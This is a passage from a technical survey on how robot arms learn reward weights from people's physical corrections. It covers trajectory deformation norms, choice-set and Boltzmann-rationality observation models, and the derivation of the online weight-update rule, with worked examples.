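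The size of the benefit depended on the environment (interaction F(1,277) = 24.5). The velocity norm clearly reduced the shortfall in the second environment, which participants found harder, but the improvement in the first was only marginally significant. The identity did not outperform the velocity norm in either environment, although one was supposed to suit it.

Participants who chose their own correction points did better than those who followed the rule (p = 0.041). Zhang and Dragan had not expected this, since their simulated user follows the same rule. People may be good at finding where a correction is most informative. But both groups were small, and the participants who chose their own points gave the corrected paths lower ratings.

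The researchers had shown everyone the best path beforehand and asked them to recreate it. This gave them an objective measure of success, but it replaced people's own preferences with assigned ones. A participant who rated how well a path matched "the trajectory that I had in mind" was partly comparing it with a path they had seen a few minutes earlier. Someone at home who just wants the mug lower may have no complete path in mind. The study also left out the Gaussian kernel, so it does not show which width works best.

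### Learning the spread from demonstrations

Zhang and Dragan say the biggest limitation of their method is that they must choose the norm in advance, and they suggest that robots learn it from the user. Dragan, Muelling and colleagues had already done something similar in *Movement Primitives via Optimization* (2015), for the problem of adapting a demonstrated path when its start or goal moves. They used the same minimisation, and proved that dynamic movement primitives, a common way to store a demonstrated motion as a spring-damper system with an added driving force, solve this problem for one particular norm. Trajectory optimisers such as CHOMP often use that norm, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). A robot can also fit the norm to examples of how a user adapts a path. In their survey *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2026), Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi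 report that the learned norm reconstructed unseen demonstrations more accurately than the default, both on synthetic data and on a robot arm.

Probabilistic movement primitives can be used for corrections in the middle of a path. They store the average of several demonstrations together with a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how the waypoints varied together. To send the path through a new point, the robot conditions this distribution on the point. *Phase Distribution in Probabilistic Movement Primitives, Representing Time Variability* (2022) gives the formula in terms of the coefficients of smooth curves. Written for waypoints, with d measured from the average path, it becomes

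V_i = d · Σ[i,t] / Σ[t,t]

This is Zhang and Dragan's solution with Σ in place of A⁻¹. The fraction is the slope of a regression line, which is how far waypoint i typically moved in the demonstrations when waypoint t moved by one unit. If every demonstrator kept the fifth waypoint at 40 centimetres to clear a shelf, the slope there is zero, and a push at the middle leaves the fifth waypoint where it is. Under any of the three fixed norms, the fifth waypoint would stay in place only if nothing but the pushed waypoint moved.

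Estimating Σ takes a lot of data because it has so many entries. Gomez-Gonzalez, Neumann and colleagues (2018) found in *Adaptation and Robust Learning of Probabilistic Movement Primitives* that standard estimates became numerically stable only after about 50 demonstrations. A prior that treats the joints as independent until there is evidence otherwise reduced this to about six, and two were enough in a coffee-making task. But people correct a robot to avoid giving complete demonstrations, so even two are more than they want to give.

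When a person repeats the same movement, a robot can use those repetitions to estimate how far to spread a correction. *Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2025) applies this to physiotherapy. One arm guides the patient, and a second arm in the therapist's hands replays the patient's movement. When the therapist's force exceeds a threshold, the system adds a point that the next round's path should pass through, and spreads the change using a covariance estimated from the patient's recent movements. The rest of the path keeps the patient's habits. The system required less corrective force and produced smoother movement than the two methods the researchers compared it with.

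Taking the spread from demonstrations causes a problem for reward learning that doesn't matter in physiotherapy. The robot is supposed to learn from the deformed path what the person who pushed it wants. If past demonstrations determine most of that path, the robot will partly learn the demonstrators' habits and attribute them to that person. *Co-active Learning to Adapt Humanoid Movement for Manipulation* (2016) uses demonstrations in a more limited way. Their variance at each moment indicates how freely the robot may change the path there, while the weights come from the user's feedback.

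### Spreads that designers still set by hand

Many recent systems use a fixed kernel. In *Fast Non-Parametric Heteroscedastic Imitation Learning With Geometric Priors* (2026), a user presses a button on the arm and moves it by hand, and the path updates continuously to follow. The researchers set the kernel's length. *ILoSA* (2021) also keeps its kernel fixed during corrections but measures closeness in space, so a correction affects other recorded points near the hand's current position, regardless of when the arm passed through them.

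Two other designs limit the spread without a kernel. *Online Imitation Learning for Manipulation via Decaying Relative Correction through Teleoperation* (2025) adds the operator's correction as a gradually shrinking offset, which moves only the path ahead. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) edits a limited window of the path leading up to the corrected pose. Its objective gives equal weight to penalties on distance from the old path and on the steps between neighbouring waypoints, which is roughly the sum of the identity and velocity norms. On a straight stretch, the change at each waypoint is therefore about 38 per cent of the change at the neighbouring waypoint closer to the corrected pose. Changing the balance between the two penalties would widen or narrow the spread, much as σ does for the Gaussian.

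All these rules spread a correction over time or space, but a push on the arm usually moves several joints together. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) learns how the joints move together from people's corrections. It finds the few combinations of joint changes that account for most of the corrections and restricts the robot's later adjustments to those combinations.

### Letting a trained model complete the path

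A generative policy, trained on many recorded movements to produce new ones, can fill in the rest of a path without an explicit norm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a movement in many small steps. The person's push replaces the first part of the planned movement, and the policy generates the rest from where the push ended. They trained the policy on 120 demonstrations in a toy kitchen, half of putting a bowl in the microwave and half of putting it in the sink.

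Physical corrections made the robot switch to the skill the user wanted in 89 per cent of trials, but only 37 per cent of trials ended in a successful, valid movement. Both happened in 30 per cent of trials, slightly below the 34 per cent that the policy reached by chance without steering. Clicking on the target in a camera image, combined with a more careful sampling method, reached 55 per cent. The two kinds of input used different sampling methods, so the push itself may not account for the whole gap. Still, a push can easily take the arm to a position absent from the training data, where the policy has little basis for completing the path. The velocity norm avoids this problem because it deforms the path into the same tent shape everywhere.

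Sampling methods that stay close to the training data have the opposite weakness. *RoboPrompt* (2026) points out that they can't produce a correction the policy has never learned, which recovery from a failure may require. Its method turns the person's input into a rough draft of the movement, which the policy then refines. An adjustable starting noise level determines how far the policy may depart from the draft.

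The robot can also avoid extrapolating if the person supplies the rest of the path. Wang and Fitzgerald worked with corrections in which the user pauses the robot and then guides it onwards. They warn that even a complete corrective path may be just an acceptable recovery from wherever the robot had ended up, so they assume only that the person prefers it to what the robot was about to do.

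## Reading a push as a choice among possible trajectories

To learn from the deformed trajectory ξ_H, the robot has to work out how well each possible setting of the weights explains it. The observation model is the formula for this likelihood.

### From forces to trajectories

Losey and colleagues begin with a model of the force itself. At each moment the person adds joint torques u_H to the robot's own torques u_R, and the probability of a particular u_H is

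P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) = exp Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ) / ∫ exp Q(x, u_R + u; θ) du

Here x is the state of the arm (its joint positions and velocities), and Q is the reward the arm would collect over the rest of the task if it moved under the combined torques now and then did whatever is best under θ. The exponential makes better pushes more likely but keeps poor ones possible. A person who chooses pushes this way is called Boltzmann-rational.

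Q takes too long to compute, because the robot needs the value while the person is still holding the arm. To find Q for a single push, the robot has to work out the best way to finish the task from wherever that push leads. It must repeat this for every other push in the integral, and again for every setting of the weights. Even with only ten torque levels for each of seven joints, there are ten million possible pushes.

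Losey and colleagues therefore apply the same kind of model to whole trajectories:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) = exp(R(ξ_H; θ) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²) / ∫ exp(R(ξ; θ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²) dξ

The reward of a complete path is θ·Φ(ξ), so scoring it requires no further planning. The second term penalizes distance from the plan, which stands for the person's effort because a harder push bends the path further. The parameter λ sets how much reward the person would give up to avoid that effort.

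It is less clear which trajectories belong in the integral. Losey and colleagues describe them as all the trajectories a person might prefer. That could mean every path the arm can follow or only the paths a push can produce, and what the robot infers depends on which is used.

### Choice sets and groundings

Jeon and colleagues supply a framework for stating such assumptions, which they call reward-rational choice. It treats any human feedback as a choice of one option, c*, from a choice set C. A grounding, ψ, maps each option to a robot trajectory, so that the robot can compute its reward. The probability of the choice is then

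P(c* | θ, C) = exp(β R(ψ(c*); θ)) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c); θ))

with the sum running over every c in C. The constant β says how reliably the person picks high-reward options. At zero, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. The formula of Losey and colleagues has no β, which amounts to setting it to 1.

When a robot shows someone two paths and asks which is better, the choice set is explicit because both know the options. A push has an implicit choice set, since the robot observes only the push and has to assume what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues take the choice set to be every change of configuration, Δq, that the person could have made at that moment. They ground each Δq as the deformed trajectory ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq, scaled so that the pushed waypoint ends up where the hand put it.

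### Three readings of one push

The same push can be interpreted as three different choices, each with its own likelihood. All three likelihoods have exp(β R(ξ_H)) in the numerator and differ only in which paths the denominator includes.

The most cautious reading has two options, the deformed trajectory and the plan:

P = exp(β R(ξ_H)) / [exp(β R(ξ_H)) + exp(β R(ξ_R))]

Here the person has shown only that ξ_H is better than the robot's planned trajectory. Jeon and colleagues call this feedback an "improvement" and suggest it as a natural interpretation of Jain and colleagues' earlier work. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also treats a correction as a comparison between two paths.

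In the second reading, which Jeon and colleagues use for physical corrections, the denominator includes the deformation that each possible push would have produced. The person has then shown that this push was better than a weaker one, a stronger one or one in another direction.

The third reading treats ξ_H as a demonstration, and the denominator covers every trajectory. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) effectively does this, although it lists corrections and demonstrations separately. Its choice set for corrections contains the differences between the present path and every other path, so adding each difference to the present path gives every trajectory.

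*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) falls between the first two readings. Its method trains a reward function to score the corrected path higher than nearby, randomly deformed versions of it.

Under the first two readings, the robot cannot learn from a push where the task should end. Every deformation has the same start and goal as the plan, so any reward for reaching a particular goal multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, and cancels. If the robot is carrying the mug to the wrong end of the table and someone pushes it towards the other end, the robot can only conclude that they wanted a more curved path to the original goal. It can learn the goal from demonstrations, because their choice set includes paths that end elsewhere.

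### What a 30-centimetre push reveals

The five-waypoint example shows how much the readings differ. Suppose the level path runs 80 centimetres above the table, which leaves room for deep pushes. The first feature is now the average height of the waypoints instead of their total height. Its weight is −1, equivalent to a weight of −0.2 on the total height used earlier. The weight on the sum of squared height changes is still −1.

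A push of depth d at the middle waypoint, spread by the velocity norm, lowers the average height by 0.6d and adds (2/3)d² to the squared height changes. Compared with the plan, its reward is

−(2/3)d² − 0.6θd

where θ is the weight of average height. Let β be 10, ignore the effort penalty for now, and suppose the person could have pushed to a depth of 0, 15, 30, 45 or 60 centimetres. They chose 30. The last row of the table compares all paths with the same two ends. Because there are infinitely many, it gives likelihoods relative to the one for a weight of −1.

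| Likelihood of the 30 cm push | θ = 0 | θ = −1 | θ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the plan | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Best of five pushes | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Best of all paths (relative) | 0.95 | 1 | 0.00003 |

With two options, the likelihood of the push keeps rising towards 1 as θ becomes more negative, meaning a stronger preference, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite. With five options, a weight of −3 becomes unlikely, because someone who cared that much would probably have pushed to 60 centimetres. The likelihood peaks at −0.67, the weight for which 30 centimetres is exactly the best depth.

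If people always chose the best option, the two-option reading would allow any weight below −0.33, and the five-option reading only weights between −0.83 and −0.5. The demonstration reading would allow none, because someone free to choose any path would pick a rounded dip, and no weight on height makes the velocity norm's straight-sided tent the best path. The person chose how deep to push, but the robot's rule produced the tent's corner, which the demonstration reading treats as evidence about the person.

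The effort penalty changes the picture again. If λ is 1 and distance is the sum of squared changes at the waypoints, the likelihoods for the five pushes become 0.05, 0.17 and 0.44. A weight of −3 is now the best explanation of the three, since even someone who cares a lot would stop at about 32 centimetres to save effort. The same push can therefore indicate a mild preference or a strong one, depending on a constant that the designer sets. (The approximation of the denominator that leads to the weight update later removes λ.)

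Wang and Fitzgerald tested the two-option reading on their real corrections by using it to infer where the person wanted the robot to go. They could do this because their users paused the arm and then guided it freely, instead of bending a path with fixed ends. They measured error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution centred on the true goal, where zero is perfect. Comparing the whole corrected path with the whole plan once gave an error of 0.70. When they compared the two paths at 30 matched points, the error fell to 0.07.

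Those results used a small neural network to score the robot's behaviour. With a weighted sum of features, the errors were 1.70 and 1.57, so the two-option reading worked much less well with the kind of reward used in online learning from pushes. The researchers also adapted an existing method that treats each step of a correction as a Boltzmann choice among possible next steps. This method had a higher error than the 30-point comparison, but it also modelled when people intervene, so the difference doesn't show which choice set is better.

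### Pushes the person could not have given

The larger choice sets work well only if the robot's assumptions about what people can do are accurate. If the level path is 40 centimetres above the table, as in the original example, nobody can push the mug down by 45 or 60. The person could choose only 0, 15 or 30 centimetres, and the likelihoods for the three weights are 0.23, 0.52 and 0.90. They pushed as far as the table allowed, but a robot that still compares this push with the two impossible ones will infer that they didn't care enough to go further.

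A person's strength also limits which pushes they can make. At the earlier spring stiffness, a 15-centimetre push takes 30 newtons and a 60-centimetre push takes 120. The next table shows how likely a 15-centimetre push is under different assumptions when the person can manage 30 newtons but not 120. A positive weight means that the person wants the mug higher.

| Depths the robot thinks were possible (cm) | θ = +1 | θ = 0 | θ = −1 | θ = −3 |
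|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 15 (correct) | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 15, 30, 45, 60 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.002 |

In the last row, the robot also omits the person's option of leaving the arm alone. This mistake is easy to make if the program lists the person's options only after it detects contact. The observed push is then the shallowest of the four, so the robot infers that the person wanted the mug higher, even though they pushed it down.

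Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) found the same kind of reversal in simulation in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. Simulated people demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. Each chose the best route from a limited set, but the robot assumed they were choosing from a different set. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right set, in 24 cases of each kind.

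| Robot's assumed set | Could the person give the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every category, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with regret as high as 24.7. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's set, as in the last row of the push example. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set, which is more likely to include the bad options that the person rejected.

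Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They imagine someone who uses a joystick to make a robot arm carry coffee and spills three quarters of it despite their best efforts. A robot that thinks they could have kept the cup upright will infer that they like spilling coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when a person always picks the best option available to them, a robot that assumes too large a set of options can become certain of the wrong reward. If the set is too small, the robot at worst learns nothing.

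The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. The disasters in the grid simulations occurred only when the assumed set both included good options the person lacked and left out bad ones they had. A set that lies wholly inside the person's real one avoids this combination, as does a set that contains the real one. In the simulations, sets that were too small did very little harm on average.

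The papers conflict on confidence. Freedman and colleagues report that too small a set of options tended to make the robot overconfident, while Jonnavittula and Losey prove the reverse. Their proof assumes a robot that treats people as perfect choosers, whereas the robot in Freedman and colleagues' simulations allowed for noise. This may not explain the whole difference, because extra rejected options would normally rule out more rewards.

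A robot can't rely on people to demonstrate everything they are able to do. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that someone choosing between two options, with β at 5 and rewards scaled from 0 to 1, has at most a 29 per cent chance of showing the worse option at least once in 50 demonstrations. Their robot therefore generates alternatives that the person could surely have given, both by adding small random deformations to the demonstration and by creating paths that would have needed fewer joystick commands or less frequent changes of command.

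Ten students tried the method with a seven-joint arm and a two-axis joystick, on three tasks designed so that they could not demonstrate what they wanted. It recovered the intended reward more accurately than either a method that assumed people could demonstrate anything or one that used only random deformations. The students also rated it higher.

An obvious equivalent for pushes is to assume that the person could have pushed less hard, but not harder. For the 30-centimetre push, this leaves depths of 0, 15 and 30 centimetres, the same set as when the table was in the way, and it again favours a weight of −3. This is right if the person pushed as far as they could, but wrong if they stopped at 30 centimetres because they wanted the mug there. The study had no tasks of the second kind.

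Whether a small set of trajectories is safe also depends on what the robot keeps from its inference. In the proof, the true reward stays among those the robot treats as possible. A robot that keeps only a MAP estimate must choose one of these rewards, and when the set of trajectories is small, the likelihood favours the most extreme reward.

### What β measures

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann rule by deriving it from satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's average reward falls short of the best available by ε. Of the many probability distributions that fit this description, the one that assumes nothing further has the highest entropy, and a standard result shows that it has the form exp(βR). Each ε corresponds to one β, and a larger ε means a smaller β.

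In the example with five pushes and a β of 10, someone with a weight of −1 falls short of the best push by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.045 if they chose at random. Someone with a weight of −3 falls short by 0.036, compared with 0.39 at random. The same β therefore describes more careful choices when more is at stake.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a different justification. Suppose the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their rewards, regardless of what else is available. If g(x) gives the odds for a difference of x, then comparing three options requires g(x)g(y) = g(x + y). If better options must also be likelier, g must be exponential. With only two options, this equation doesn't apply, and any increasing function of the difference works. The two-option reading of a push therefore doesn't depend on the Boltzmann rule, and Wang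 and Fitzgerald used a normal curve instead.

We can infer only the product of β and the reward scale from choices. As Pitis points out, asking for the right β therefore makes no sense until the scale is fixed. The five-waypoint example fixes it by giving squared changes in height a weight of −1. Multiplying both weights by ten and setting β to 1 would give the same probabilities.

Once the scale is fixed, setting β too low is safer than setting it too high, according to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They prove that when a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of their true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If someone with a weight of −3 pushes to only 30 centimetres, that likelihood is 0.02 at β = 10 and 0.20 at β = 1. But at β = 1, the likelihood is also about 0.20 for weights of 0 and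 −1, so the robot learns almost nothing from the push.

### Objections to the choice model

People are biased as well as noisy. Someone might always push too little because they expect the arm to be fragile, and random noise can't describe that. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β can still help. They gave simulated people four known rewards, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and estimated β from the results. A robot using this estimate learned better than one using a default of 1, even when the feedback was systematically biased. The estimate helped mainly by making the robot rely less on poor feedback, which limits the damage but doesn't correct the bias. The experiments covered demonstrations, comparisons and commands to stop, but not pushes, which may behave differently.

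A single β may also be too crude. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β, on the grounds that people with limited attention control some features more reliably than others. If someone accidentally tilts a cup while pressing it down, the change in height should get a high β and the change in tilt a low one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies β between observations, giving less weight to those that a bias has probably affected. The paper is about training language models on human preferences, but it suggests that the approach could extend to other kinds of choice.

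The most serious problem with larger choice sets is that the Boltzmann rule counts near-duplicates separately. In *LESS is More: Rethinking Probabilistic Models of Human Behavior*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people online to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Another group saw two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann rule predicted that only 23 per cent of this group would go left, but 41 per cent did. The researchers' alternative divides the exponential of each route's reward by a measure of how many similar routes there are. It predicted 47.5 per cent, which did not differ significantly from the observed figure, although the group had only 37 people.

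Pushes vary continuously, so every push has near-duplicates, and the robot's designer decides how many to include in the list. In the example with five depths, a weight of −1 explained the 30-centimetre push better than a weight of 0, giving it a probability of 0.24 rather than 0.20. Adding depths of 50 and 55 centimetres reverses the order, with probabilities of 0.16 for −1 and 0.18 for 0. The person's push is the same, but the list now samples deep pushes more finely. Spacing the samples evenly avoids this distortion, but the result still depends on where the designer ends the range.

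People also choose according to what they believe will happen. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give the example of someone who sends a robot on a grid away from a treasure because they wrongly think the grid wraps around. A model that assumes correct beliefs would infer that the person values the place they sent it to. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each partial path by its reward plus the person's estimate of the reward that will follow, and they show that this can recover the person's goals even when the estimate is wrong.

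A deformed trajectory already runs to the goal, so nothing is left to estimate at its end. The person is more likely to be mistaken about the robot's plan, which they usually can't see. Jeon and colleagues allow for this when they model punishment, by comparing the robot's path with the one the person expected. A push might need similar treatment. For example, someone who lifts the mug to clear a box may not know that the robot was about to steer around it. They are comparing the higher path with a collision, but the robot compares it with its own safe plan and infers that they like the mug held high.

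## From the choice model to a shift in the feature weights

The observation model gives the probability of a push for any one setting of the weights. To learn from the push, the robot has to work backwards and find the setting that best explains it, while the person is still holding the arm. Losey and colleagues get there through a series of approximations that end in one line of arithmetic:

θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

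The robot subtracts the feature totals of its plan from those of the deformed path, multiplies the difference by the step size α, and adds the result to its weights. The most important approximation is in the denominator of the observation model, and it makes the rule accurate for small steps but unreliable for large ones.

### Separating learning from acting

The derivation starts from the partially observable decision problem, in which the weights are hidden. The robot holds a belief b(θ), meaning a probability for every possible setting of the weights. After each push it multiplies the belief by the observation model and rescales:

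b_new(θ) = P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) b(θ) / ∫ P(u_H | x, u_R; θ′) b(θ′) dθ′

The robot neither tests the person's reactions nor plans around future pushes, as an exact solution would. Losey and colleagues arrive at this by assuming that the robot will know the weights at the next time step. This is the QMDP approximation, which they take from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The value of a torque is then a simple average over the belief:

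Q(x, u_R, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, u_R; θ) dθ

The robot could dip the mug briefly to test whether the person pushes it back up. Under the QMDP assumption, this test has no value because the robot will learn what the person wants a moment later anyway. The problem then separates into acting well under the current belief and updating that belief after a push. The assumption is false, and because the robot never runs such tests, it learns only when the person chooses to push. This may be an advantage when the robot is carrying a full mug of coffee near someone.

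### One estimate instead of a belief

Averaging over every setting of the weights is still too slow, so the robot replaces the belief with the MAP estimate, θ̂. A robot that commits to a complete path needs only one list of weights anyway, however uncertain it is. This is because the reward is linear in the weights, so the average reward of a path under the belief is θ̄·Φ(ξ), where θ̄ is the mean of the belief.

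Strictly, that list should be the mean of the belief, not its most probable setting (the MAP estimate). The two are the same for a Gaussian belief but can differ for a lopsided one. If the weight of height is −1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, the mean is −0.4 but the MAP estimate is 0, so a robot that plans with the MAP estimate would leave the mug where it was.

The robot also plans whole paths instead of choosing torques one at a time, and it interprets each push as a deformed path. The remaining step is to compute θ̂ from these paths.

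### Combining several pushes

Suppose the person has pushed several times, and push k turned the plan ξ_R^k into the deformed path ξ_H^k. Losey and colleagues assume that the pushes are conditionally independent: for a given setting of the weights, one push makes another neither more nor less likely. Their probabilities then multiply, and the logarithms add:

θ̂ = arg max [ Σ ln P(ξ_H^k | ξ_R^k; θ) + ln P(θ) ]

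This is reasonable when someone pushes the robot at two different points in the task and wants the same thing both times. It is wrong when one push repairs a side effect of another, so *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) scores the whole sequence jointly.

The prior, P(θ), is a Gaussian centred on the initial weights θ̂₀:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−‖θ − θ̂₀‖² / 2α)

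Here α is the variance of the prior, which is the same for every weight. A large α means the initial guess may be far off, so the robot should be ready to change its weights a lot.

### Approximating the denominator

The likelihood of a push still has an integral in its denominator:

∫ exp(R(ξ; θ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²) dξ

It runs over every path, and the robot would need its value for every setting of the weights. Laplace's method replaces the exponent with a quadratic function, which turns the integrand into a Gaussian bell whose total has a known formula. Write a nearby path as ξ_R + V. Let g be the gradient of the reward at ξ_R, and M the negative curvature, meaning the matrix of second derivatives of the exponent with the sign reversed. Then

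R(ξ; θ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_R‖² ≈ R(ξ_R; θ) + g·V − ½VᵀMV

If M is positive definite, the integral comes to

exp(R(ξ_R; θ) + ½gᵀM⁻¹g) × (2π)^(n/2) / √(det M)

where n is the number of coordinates that can change. The founding papers go directly from the expansion to a shorter result, which keeps only exp(R(ξ_R; θ)):

P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) ≈ exp(R(ξ_H; θ) − R(ξ_R; θ) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Every path other than ξ_H and ξ_R has dropped out. The term ½gᵀM⁻¹g and the determinant of M have also dropped out, although both can depend on θ.

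### The update and a worked example

Because the reward is θ·Φ(ξ), the quantity to maximise is now

Σ θ·(Φ(ξ_H^k) − Φ(ξ_R^k)) − ‖θ − θ̂₀‖² / 2α

The effort penalty λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖² does not contain θ, so it has no effect on the maximum. Setting the gradient to zero gives

θ̂ = θ̂₀ + α Σ (Φ(ξ_H^k) − Φ(ξ_R^k))

Each push adds one term to the sum, so the robot can discard the earlier pushes and add the newest term to its current estimate, which is the update at the start of this section. Zhang and Dragan centre the prior on the current weights instead of the initial ones, but the result is the same because a log-likelihood that is linear in θ shifts a Gaussian without narrowing it. For the same reason, the robot's estimate never becomes more certain, and the robot uses the same α for every push.

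In the five-waypoint example, the reward again combines the mean height, with weight θ, and the sum of squared height steps, with weight −1. The weight θ starts at zero, so the plan is level. The usual 30-centimetre push at the middle waypoint, spread by the velocity norm, lowers the mean height by 18 centimetres, so the feature difference ΔΦ is −0.18 metres. With α = 3, the new weight is −0.54.

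Each unit of θ shifts the five waypoints of the best path by 25, 40, 45, 40 and 25 centimetres. At the new weight, θ = −0.54, the new plan therefore dips by 24 centimetres in the middle and by 13.5 centimetres at the first and last waypoints.

The result depends on the units of the features. If the feature were total height instead of mean height, ΔΦ would be five times as large, and so would the step. One unit of weight on the total is also equivalent to five units on the mean, so the same push with the same α would have 25 times the effect. Losey and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling their features to lie between 0 and 1.

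Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, keep the approximate likelihood but give each weight its own prior variance, α_i. They designed their system for people who speak while they correct a robot. A language model picks out the features that a remark is about, and the other features get a variance close to zero, so their weights hardly move. The language model also proposes a shift, m_i, for each weight. With s as the variance of that proposal, the update is

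change in θ_i = (s ΔΦ_i + m_i) / (s/α_i + 1)

A vague remark makes s large, which reduces the formula to the original rule, α_i ΔΦ_i, while a clear remark makes s small, so the weight moves by about m_i. In a simulated arm task where avoiding an obstacle also meant moving away from the goal, the error in the learned weights was 0.102 with the original rule and 0.044 with the full method. When language only selected which weights could move, the error was 0.100, so almost all of the improvement in that task came from the proposed shifts. In a driving simulator, 15 non-experts taught the system more accurately with remarks and steering corrections together than with steering corrections alone (p = 0.040).

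The one-weight-per-push variant by Losey and colleagues needs no language: it updates the weight whose feature changed most.

### Two older methods with the same update

Two earlier methods use the same formula without this chain of approximations. One is coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) developed in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* for systems such as search engines. The system proposes something, such as a ranked list of results, and the user returns a version that is better but not necessarily the best. Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with all weights at zero and proposes whatever scores highest. It then adds the features of the user's version to the weights and subtracts those of its own. If the proposal is a planned trajectory and the user's version is ξ_H, this is the update with α = 1.

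The preference perceptron doesn't need a model of how people choose, so it has no β and no denominator. It requires only that the user's version tends to be an improvement. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this with data from a web-search study of 16 students. They moved the clicked results to the top of the list, and the new ranking was better than the original for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent.

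The missing α makes no difference if every weight starts at zero. Multiplying every update by the same number multiplies every weight by that number, and the best path stays the same. α matters in the founding studies because the weight on velocity is fixed and the robot learns the other weights relative to it.

The other method is maximum margin planning. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted outdoor robots to learn from example routes which terrain to avoid. In the notation used here, with an example path ξ_E, they minimise

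½κ‖θ‖² + max over ξ of [θ·Φ(ξ) + L(ξ)] − θ·Φ(ξ_E)

The loss L(ξ) is larger for paths that differ more from the example. Minimising the whole expression favours weights under which the example beats every alternative, and beats very different alternatives by a wide margin. The constant κ penalises large weights. If ξ* is the path that maximises the bracket, one downhill step is

θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξ_E) − Φ(ξ*) − κθ)

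Without the loss, ξ* is the best path under the current weights, ξ_R. If we also remove the κθ term and treat ξ_H as the example, we get the update for pushes. Ratliff and colleagues had already suggested an online version in which the robot receives corrections to a path it proposed.

Both of the removed terms had a purpose. A later paper, *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2007), compared training with and without the loss, using 600 training examples from optical character recognition. Without the loss, the method was a perceptron, which overfitted very quickly and made more errors on new examples. The κθ term pulls the weights back towards zero at every step, so in the five-waypoint example it would stop identical pushes from driving the weight past −0.18/κ.

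The formula also has a different interpretation in these methods, where it is one gradient descent step on a loss, after which the robot replans and takes another step. In the 2007 paper, the perceptron's loss is the highest reward any path can achieve under θ minus the reward of the example. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) likewise obtains the coactive update by differentiating a convex loss. Bajcsy and colleagues also call their rule an online gradient, but they derive it by solving for the location of a maximum. Taking a gradient step and solving for a maximum generally give different results, and they agree here only because the shortened denominator makes the log-likelihood linear.

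### Comparing the update with the exact gradient

The model of people as Boltzmann-rational over whole paths comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and it is still in use. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses the maximum entropy principle to learn weights, while spoken corrections change the list of features. For this model, the exact gradient of the log-likelihood is

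Φ(ξ_H) − E[Φ(ξ)]

The second term is the expected feature total, which is the average over all paths weighted by their probability under θ. It comes from differentiating the logarithm of the denominator. The update replaces this average with Φ(ξ_R), the feature total of the single path ξ_R.

Researchers in other fields make the same substitution when the average takes too much computation. *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2015) uses the single most probable outcome and notes that this should work best when the distribution has low entropy, meaning that most of the probability lies close to that outcome. For pushes, this corresponds to a large β. *Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics* (2016) describes the limiting case in a related model, where the average becomes the single best outcome as the temperature, the counterpart of 1/β, falls to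 zero.

With β = 1, the five-waypoint example is far from that limit. The model allows such jagged paths that the height of the middle waypoint has a standard deviation of 87 centimetres. The update for mean height still starts with exactly the right gradient, because the paths are spread symmetrically around the plan and their average mean height equals the plan's.

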